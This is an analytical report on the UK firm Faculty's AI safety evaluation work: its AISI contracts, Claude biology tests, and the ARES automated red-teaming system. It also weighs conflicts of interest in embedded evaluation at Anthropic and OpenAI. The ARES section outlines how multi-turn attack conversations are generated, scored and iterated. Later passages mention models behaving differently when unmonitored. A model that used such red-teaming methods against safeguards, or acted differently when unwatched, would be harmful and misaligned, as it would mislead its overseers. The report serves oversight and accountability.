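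Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, won the largest of these contracts against 17 other bidders. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) weighted quality at 70 per cent, price at 20 and social value at 10. Thirteen of the 18 bids came from small or medium-sized organisations. The contract's initial £2.5 million exceeds Faculty's total earnings from its three awards, so Faculty was an early and important supplier to AISI but not a dominant one.

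AISI's early 2024 contract with Faculty cost about £350,000 a month, against £77,000 a month for Pattern Labs, but it covered four areas. If those were separate projects of similar size, each cost about £88,000 a month, only slightly more than Pattern Labs charged. Faculty's safeguards survey cost about £65,000 a month. These comparisons are crude because the notices don't show how many people worked on each project or how much computing they used. They give no sign that AISI grossly overpaid, but they can't show that it got a good price.

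None of Faculty's three notices mentions a published result. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, and Ilott and Leung explain that it can't release all its findings because they often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or details of a biological test, but a weaker one to withhold a general account of what a contractor did, how many people took part and whether the work answered the question. Outsiders can't judge how much Faculty contributed to AISI's conclusions without such an account.

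### Tests for OpenAI and Anthropic

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its tests and risks. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) lists Faculty as one of six organisations that red-teamed o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. The others were Apollo Research, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and Virtue AI.

OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of o1 from October to early December 2024, and had given testers earlier models in the series that summer. Their work covered cybersecurity, deception, AI research skills and breaches of OpenAI's content rules. The o1 system card has separate accounts of what Apollo, Gray Swan and METR found, but none for Faculty, so it is evidence that OpenAI used the firm but not of how good the firm's work was. OpenAI adds that taking part didn't mean endorsing its release plans.

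Anthropic's system cards are much more informative. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic worked with Faculty on six tasks in computational biology, the use of software to analyse genes and proteins. The tasks were meant to test whether a model could do computer-based research that would speed up work on dangerous pathogens.

The model worked in a sealed computing environment with standard scientific software. It had to search large databases, choose its tools, run a multi-step analysis and fix its own mistakes. Graders scored each result on a continuous scale, so a partly successful attempt received partial credit. Outside partners helped set a lower and an upper threshold for each task. A model that scored below the lower threshold was too weak at that task to cause much concern. Staff from Anthropic and specialists from Faculty also read many transcripts, which was useful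 because a score alone doesn't show how the model reached its result.

Three Claude models scored clearly below the lower threshold on four of the six tasks. On one of the other two tasks, half of the attempts by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above that threshold. Anthropic concluded that both models were still far from speeding up this kind of research.

It also found a flaw in the test, which was supposed to measure original analysis. On some tasks, models could score very highly by finding the answer in published papers or remembering it from training, so a high score may not show that a model can do the analysis itself. A low score is still reassuring if the testers prompted the model well, because the model failed even with the chance to look up the answer.

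By November 2025 the test was giving less reassurance. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed the lower threshold on three of the six tasks, the same three as earlier models. When a model crosses it, the task can no longer rule out the danger, though this doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. Anthropic then has to rely more on other evidence, such as uplift studies and expert red teaming. The contents of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 list a test of the same name.

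This is the best public evidence of Faculty's skill as an evaluator. The tasks were realistic and could distinguish weaker performance from stronger, and Anthropic, a leading developer, used them for at least two generations of models. But Anthropic ran the tests and wrote up the results, and Faculty was one of several contributors. Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio supplied other biological tests for the same models.

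### Does Faculty's automated red teaming work?

In June 2026 Faculty described ARES, the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System, which it had developed with SecureBio to address the limits of manual red teaming. Clarke (2026) explains in *Beyond manual red teaming* that an expert may have as little as ten hours to explore a whole area of misuse, which is enough to follow only a few conversations in depth. Two experts who start with the same question may also take their conversations in very different directions. This makes it hard to compare models.

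ARES has four parts. A generator writes opening questions on a topic that the expert chooses. A simulator plays the attacker and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. A rater scores the conversation for qualities such as accuracy, detail and the model's willingness to help, and cites passages to support its scores. An orchestrator then passes the questions that started the highest-scoring conversations to the generator, which writes new, related ones. The expert can take over any conversation.

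Seven biologists from SecureBio tried ARES on two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, and Faculty varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either method. Participants had a median of five conversations per session in the chat window, some as long as 50 messages, and generated hundreds across their ARES sessions.

Risk scores generally rose with ARES, though not all the increases were statistically significant. The clearest increase was in willingness, which rose significantly on both models. Some participants found the answers they got with ARES more detailed and easier to act on, but working by hand was still better for creative or very specific questioning.

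Sheer volume could explain much of this. If each conversation has a chance *q* of producing a seriously harmful answer, and conversations are independent, then the chance of seeing at least one in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose that *q* is 2 per cent. An expert who holds five conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer, while a system that holds 200 has a 98 per cent chance. ARES would therefore outperform the expert even if its questions were no better and its feedback loop did nothing. That would still be useful, because real attackers can try many times too. But a much simpler program might then do just as well. Clarke lists the value of the feedback loop among the questions Faculty has yet to settle.

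Experts who use ARES don't have time to read hundreds of conversations, so they depend on the rater to pick out the important ones. If the rater misses a subtly dangerous answer, the expert may never open that conversation. Participants had mixed trust in the rater's scores, and Clarke accepts that the scores need to match human judgement more closely.

The trial was small, its participants came from the organisation that helped to build the system, and Faculty reported the results itself. It is also unclear whether ARES works on models with strong safeguards. Those are the models Faculty will test as Anthropic's embedded evaluator, a role that includes red teaming and safeguard tests, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). ARES looks like a promising way to widen a search, but there is no good evidence yet that it finds the worst problems.

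The money for ARES came from the AI Safety Fund, which picked 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million in total. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* doesn't list Faculty's share. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors support the fund. One of those donors, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Faculty.

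### Marc Warner on regulating powerful AI

Marc Warner has argued for stricter rules than many people who sell AI have. In June 2023, three months before the Taskforce hired Faculty, he told the BBC that governments might eventually have to ban some very powerful systems. He was then a member of the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised the government.

Warner distinguished AI built for a particular task from artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought society could regulate task-specific AI much like other technology. For general systems, he wanted strong requirements for transparency and audits, and more built-in safety technology. He also suggested a possible limit on the computing power behind a model, and said that governments, not technology companies, should make such decisions.

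Compulsory audits would bring business to firms like Faculty, so Warner had a commercial interest in them. His support for a ban is harder to explain by commercial interest, and he was interested in AI safety before his company sold safety work. A ban based on computing power is relatively easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing, so a fixed limit would let through increasingly capable models. An audit examines the model itself but is only as good as its tests, and Anthropic's trouble with leaked answers shows that even a careful test can easily measure the wrong thing.

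## Can Faculty judge AI companies independently?

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty was testing AI models for AISI while also reselling OpenAI's models and working on AI for military drones. Critics objected to the military work on ethical grounds. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Faculty might have to judge products it was selling. These complaints need separate answers, because a company could test a chatbot fairly or have a serious conflict of interest whether or not it does military work.

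### The drone work

Jolly (2025) reported in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* that a defence industry partner credited Faculty with experience of putting AI models on drones. A press release from Hadean, a British startup that partnered with Faculty, described their joint work on "subject identification, tracking object movement, and exploring autonomous swarming development, deployment and operations". The software would pick out a person or object, follow it as it moved, and help a group of drones act together.

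The Guardian understood that the work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. Rainbow Radio's *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), a repost of the newspaper's longer online version, adds that Faculty cited confidentiality agreements and would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force. There is good evidence that Faculty worked on AI for military drones, but none here that it built weapons that choose their own targets. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because software that tracks a moving vehicle is useful both for watching it and for hitting it.

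Faculty said in its defence that it helps military clients build "safer, more robust solutions", has strict ethical policies and follows the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI. It also pointed to a decade of work on AI safety, including work against terrorism and child sexual abuse. This is a reasonable answer if you think the armed forces should use AI and the main risk is that someone does it badly. But the guidelines come from the ministry that buys the weapons. The answer also won't satisfy people who want the technology banned, as the Green Party did. In 2023 a House of Lords committee took a more moderate position and asked the government to seek an international agreement on how humanitarian law applies to lethal drones.

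None of this gives Faculty a reason to misjudge a language model. Faculty would have one if it were testing a model that it was also building into a drone, but the Guardian reported no such case.

### Selling OpenAI's models while testing for AISI

The resale business is a more direct problem, because Faculty could have lost sales after a harsh finding about an OpenAI model or gained them after one about a competitor's. Faculty had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, but didn't tell the Guardian which other companies' models it had tested. Politico had already reported that experts were worried about a possible conflict of interest in the AISI work.

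The government replied that Faculty and its staff were "not conflicted through the development of their own model". That is true, and it rules out the most obvious conflict, but a firm can also have a conflict if it makes money from selling other companies' models.

Faculty reported sales of £32 million and a loss of £4.4 million for the year to March 2024. The two AISI contracts that began that year were worth £1.54 million, or just under 5 per cent of sales. The Guardian had no figure for what Faculty earned from reselling OpenAI's models. If Faculty earned much more from resale than from AISI, the company had more to lose by upsetting OpenAI than by disappointing AISI.

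Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, objected that Faculty held many government AI contracts and also tested models for AISI. She compared this to being poacher and gamekeeper, "doing both roles at the same time". But an NHS contract doesn't give Faculty a reason to test OpenAI's models leniently, so the number of contracts matters less than who profits from a good test result.

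Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, asked better questions about how Faculty kept its advice to AISI unbiased and how it avoided using what it learned there in the rest of its business. AISI's survey of safeguards, for example, involved studying the weak points of several closed models, and that knowledge is valuable to anyone selling one of them. A firm can deal with this by separating its teams or by refusing to test any model it sells. Faculty replied that it was a world-leading expert whom governments and developers trusted, which addressed its competence but not the incentives he had asked about.

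The Guardian disclosed a small conflict of its own. Its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, invests in the venture capital firm Mercuri, which holds a minority stake in Faculty. If this stake had any effect, it should have made the article more favourable to Faculty. If Faculty had similarly disclosed which models it had tested and which it sold, it would have answered a good part of Sanchez-Graells's question.

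### The agreement with Anthropic

The conflict-of-interest question arose again in September 2026, on a much larger scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay committing the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wanted the evaluators to report incidents, help assess how the company trains its models and check that it kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, which had bought Faculty that spring, and put Faculty in charge of the work.

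Faculty's tasks include red teaming, safeguard tests and alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Most of this resembles the firm's earlier work, but the planned access is new. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to employees directly.

Giving testers an employee's access could make a large difference. Suppose a company runs a safety test five times with slightly different settings and reports only the most flattering result. An outside tester would see one good score, but someone with an employee's access could find the other four or ask the engineer who ran the tests.

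Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". These are spending forecasts, not a $2 billion contract, with no stated price for Faculty's evaluation. Spread evenly, that is about $200 million a year from each company. Faculty's total sales in the year to March 2024 were roughly $40 million, so the money presumably covers far more than one evaluation team.

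Anthropic did not announce the fee, the size of the team or a start date. It also did not explain what happens if Faculty reaches a conclusion that Anthropic disputes. This is probably the most important omission, because an evaluator's independence is hardest to maintain when it has found something bad, and a rule about who makes the final decision matters most then. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

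### How much Claude business does Accenture have?

Anthropic pays for the evaluation and is also Accenture's business partner. Nine months earlier, the two companies had formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. According to Anthropic (2025), about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and Accenture would set up a practice devoted to it. The companies also planned to invest together in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they would design new products for clients, according to Business Wire. They have also launched a cybersecurity product together, Cyber.AI, and Accenture offers clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts".

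Accenture is also a big Anthropic customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, describes Accenture as the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The claim seems to be based on the December 2025 announcement, which TechInformed reported as saying that tens of thousands of Accenture developers "will be using" the tool. That was a plan, and the number who now use it may be higher or lower.

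So if Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt a product that Faculty's parent company sells, uses and has invested in. Faculty's position with OpenAI in 2025 raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

However, Accenture is a huge company with many clients, and it could survive losing Anthropic's business. It also has a good reason to want Claude's faults found early, because its clients would be angry if they discovered them first. This incentive is strongest for faults that clients would notice, such as a model leaking their data. Clients might never find out about the faults an alignment assessment is meant to catch, such as a model behaving differently when there are no signs of monitoring, and reporting those faults could still reduce sales.

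Accenture's size may also be the wrong measure of Faculty's independence. The evaluators work for Faculty, which is small, and a well-funded programme with Anthropic could easily become its most important business. The managers running that programme might feel they had to keep the contract, even though Accenture could afford to lose it.

Faculty's older business raises the opposite concern, because if the company still resells OpenAI's models, Anthropic is letting a competitor's sales partner watch its training runs. Sanchez-Graells's question about the use of inside knowledge would then apply to Anthropic's secrets.

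### What the researchers asked for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan all signed in a personal capacity. The signatories welcomed the AI companies' calls for embedded evaluators. Under their conditions, an organisation that evaluates a frontier AI company should not belong to it, "should not have other significant commercial business" with it, and should not accept payment that depends on the findings.

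The signatories also wanted:

- several evaluators at each company, free to disclose where they disagree
- publication of methods and findings, with redactions only for reasons such as security and privacy
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report
- the access that a company's own senior risk staff have

The letter doesn't mention Accenture and may well have been drafted without knowledge of the deal. But Accenture seems unlikely to meet the condition on commercial business, because a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff are significant by any ordinary meaning of the word.

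Some signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation and would benefit from a rule that excludes large consultancies. They include the head of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's 12 member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through wealthy donors and staff who move back and forth. One example is Page Hedley, who signed the letter as chief executive of Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

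The letter cites the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of good terms. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

The point about invitations is good and applies to every evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter. Accenture still has a conflict of interest, because it has the same worry about future access and also a large sales business. The rule can still be a good one even if the people who wrote it have conflicts too.

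### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic conceded part of the case against the deal in its announcement. Stanciuc reports that the company will fund the work directly, while saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that neither source exists yet. That last claim is mostly fair, because although the AI Safety Fund, which paid for Faculty's ARES project, is a pooled fund, it is small, and embedding teams inside AI companies would cost much more than its research grants.

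The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic is paying, but not why it chose a company that sells Claude. The most likely reason is that Accenture can hire and train people on a scale that a research non-profit can't. Anthropic instead says it chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful, but Accenture gets it from the same work that creates its conflict of interest.

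Anthropic also replied that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. It is right about responsibility, so it can't blame Faculty if a test misses something, but this has no bearing on Faculty's independence. Non-exclusivity helps more, because another team testing the same model could expose an evaluator that softens its findings. How much it helps depends on what the other team can see and publish.

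In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is weaker than the one in the researchers' letter. Accenture does significant business with Anthropic without depending on it, so it probably passes Anthropic's test on dependence and fails the letter's.

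### The terms for METR and for OpenAI's assessors

The October update also announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, had begun work inside Anthropic. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto the conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

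METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It has no Claude practice to protect. Gyges, writing before the October terms came out, still doubted that METR could be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Anthropic could also take back any power METR has over it. Friendships can bias a report just as money can, and a firm can't end them the way it can end a sales contract. But METR's income doesn't rise when Claude sells well, and I expect that to matter most when a finding is commercially damaging.

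OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside assessors. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but the terms are narrower. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope. The assessors can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator and company | Team and length | Access | Publication |
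|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not announced | Less than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to an employee's | Yes, with some redactions but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
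| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Records of one large training run | Yes, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The internal workings of models | Mainly advises OpenAI, with some findings public |

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the most detailed published terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This compromise protects private conversations while still making it awkward for OpenAI to hide a finding.

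Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than promised. Accenture isn't the only company with commercial ties. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

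On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. The public could learn this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right essential to the project.

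### What can Accenture see and publish?

Accenture's position at Anthropic is weaker than the September announcement implied. In that announcement, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. According to its October update, METR had that access, but other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, had less access and narrower rights to publish. Accenture's access may grow as the work develops, but in October it had both a larger commercial interest in Claude than METR and less freedom to report on it.

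Some work had probably begun by then, because Anthropic wrote on 15 October that it was "also working with" Accenture as an evaluator. It gave no start date and presented no findings from Accenture. Faculty's earlier work doesn't settle the matter. Faculty had helped write biology tests for Claude well before the partnership, but a contractor can do that without seeing a training run.
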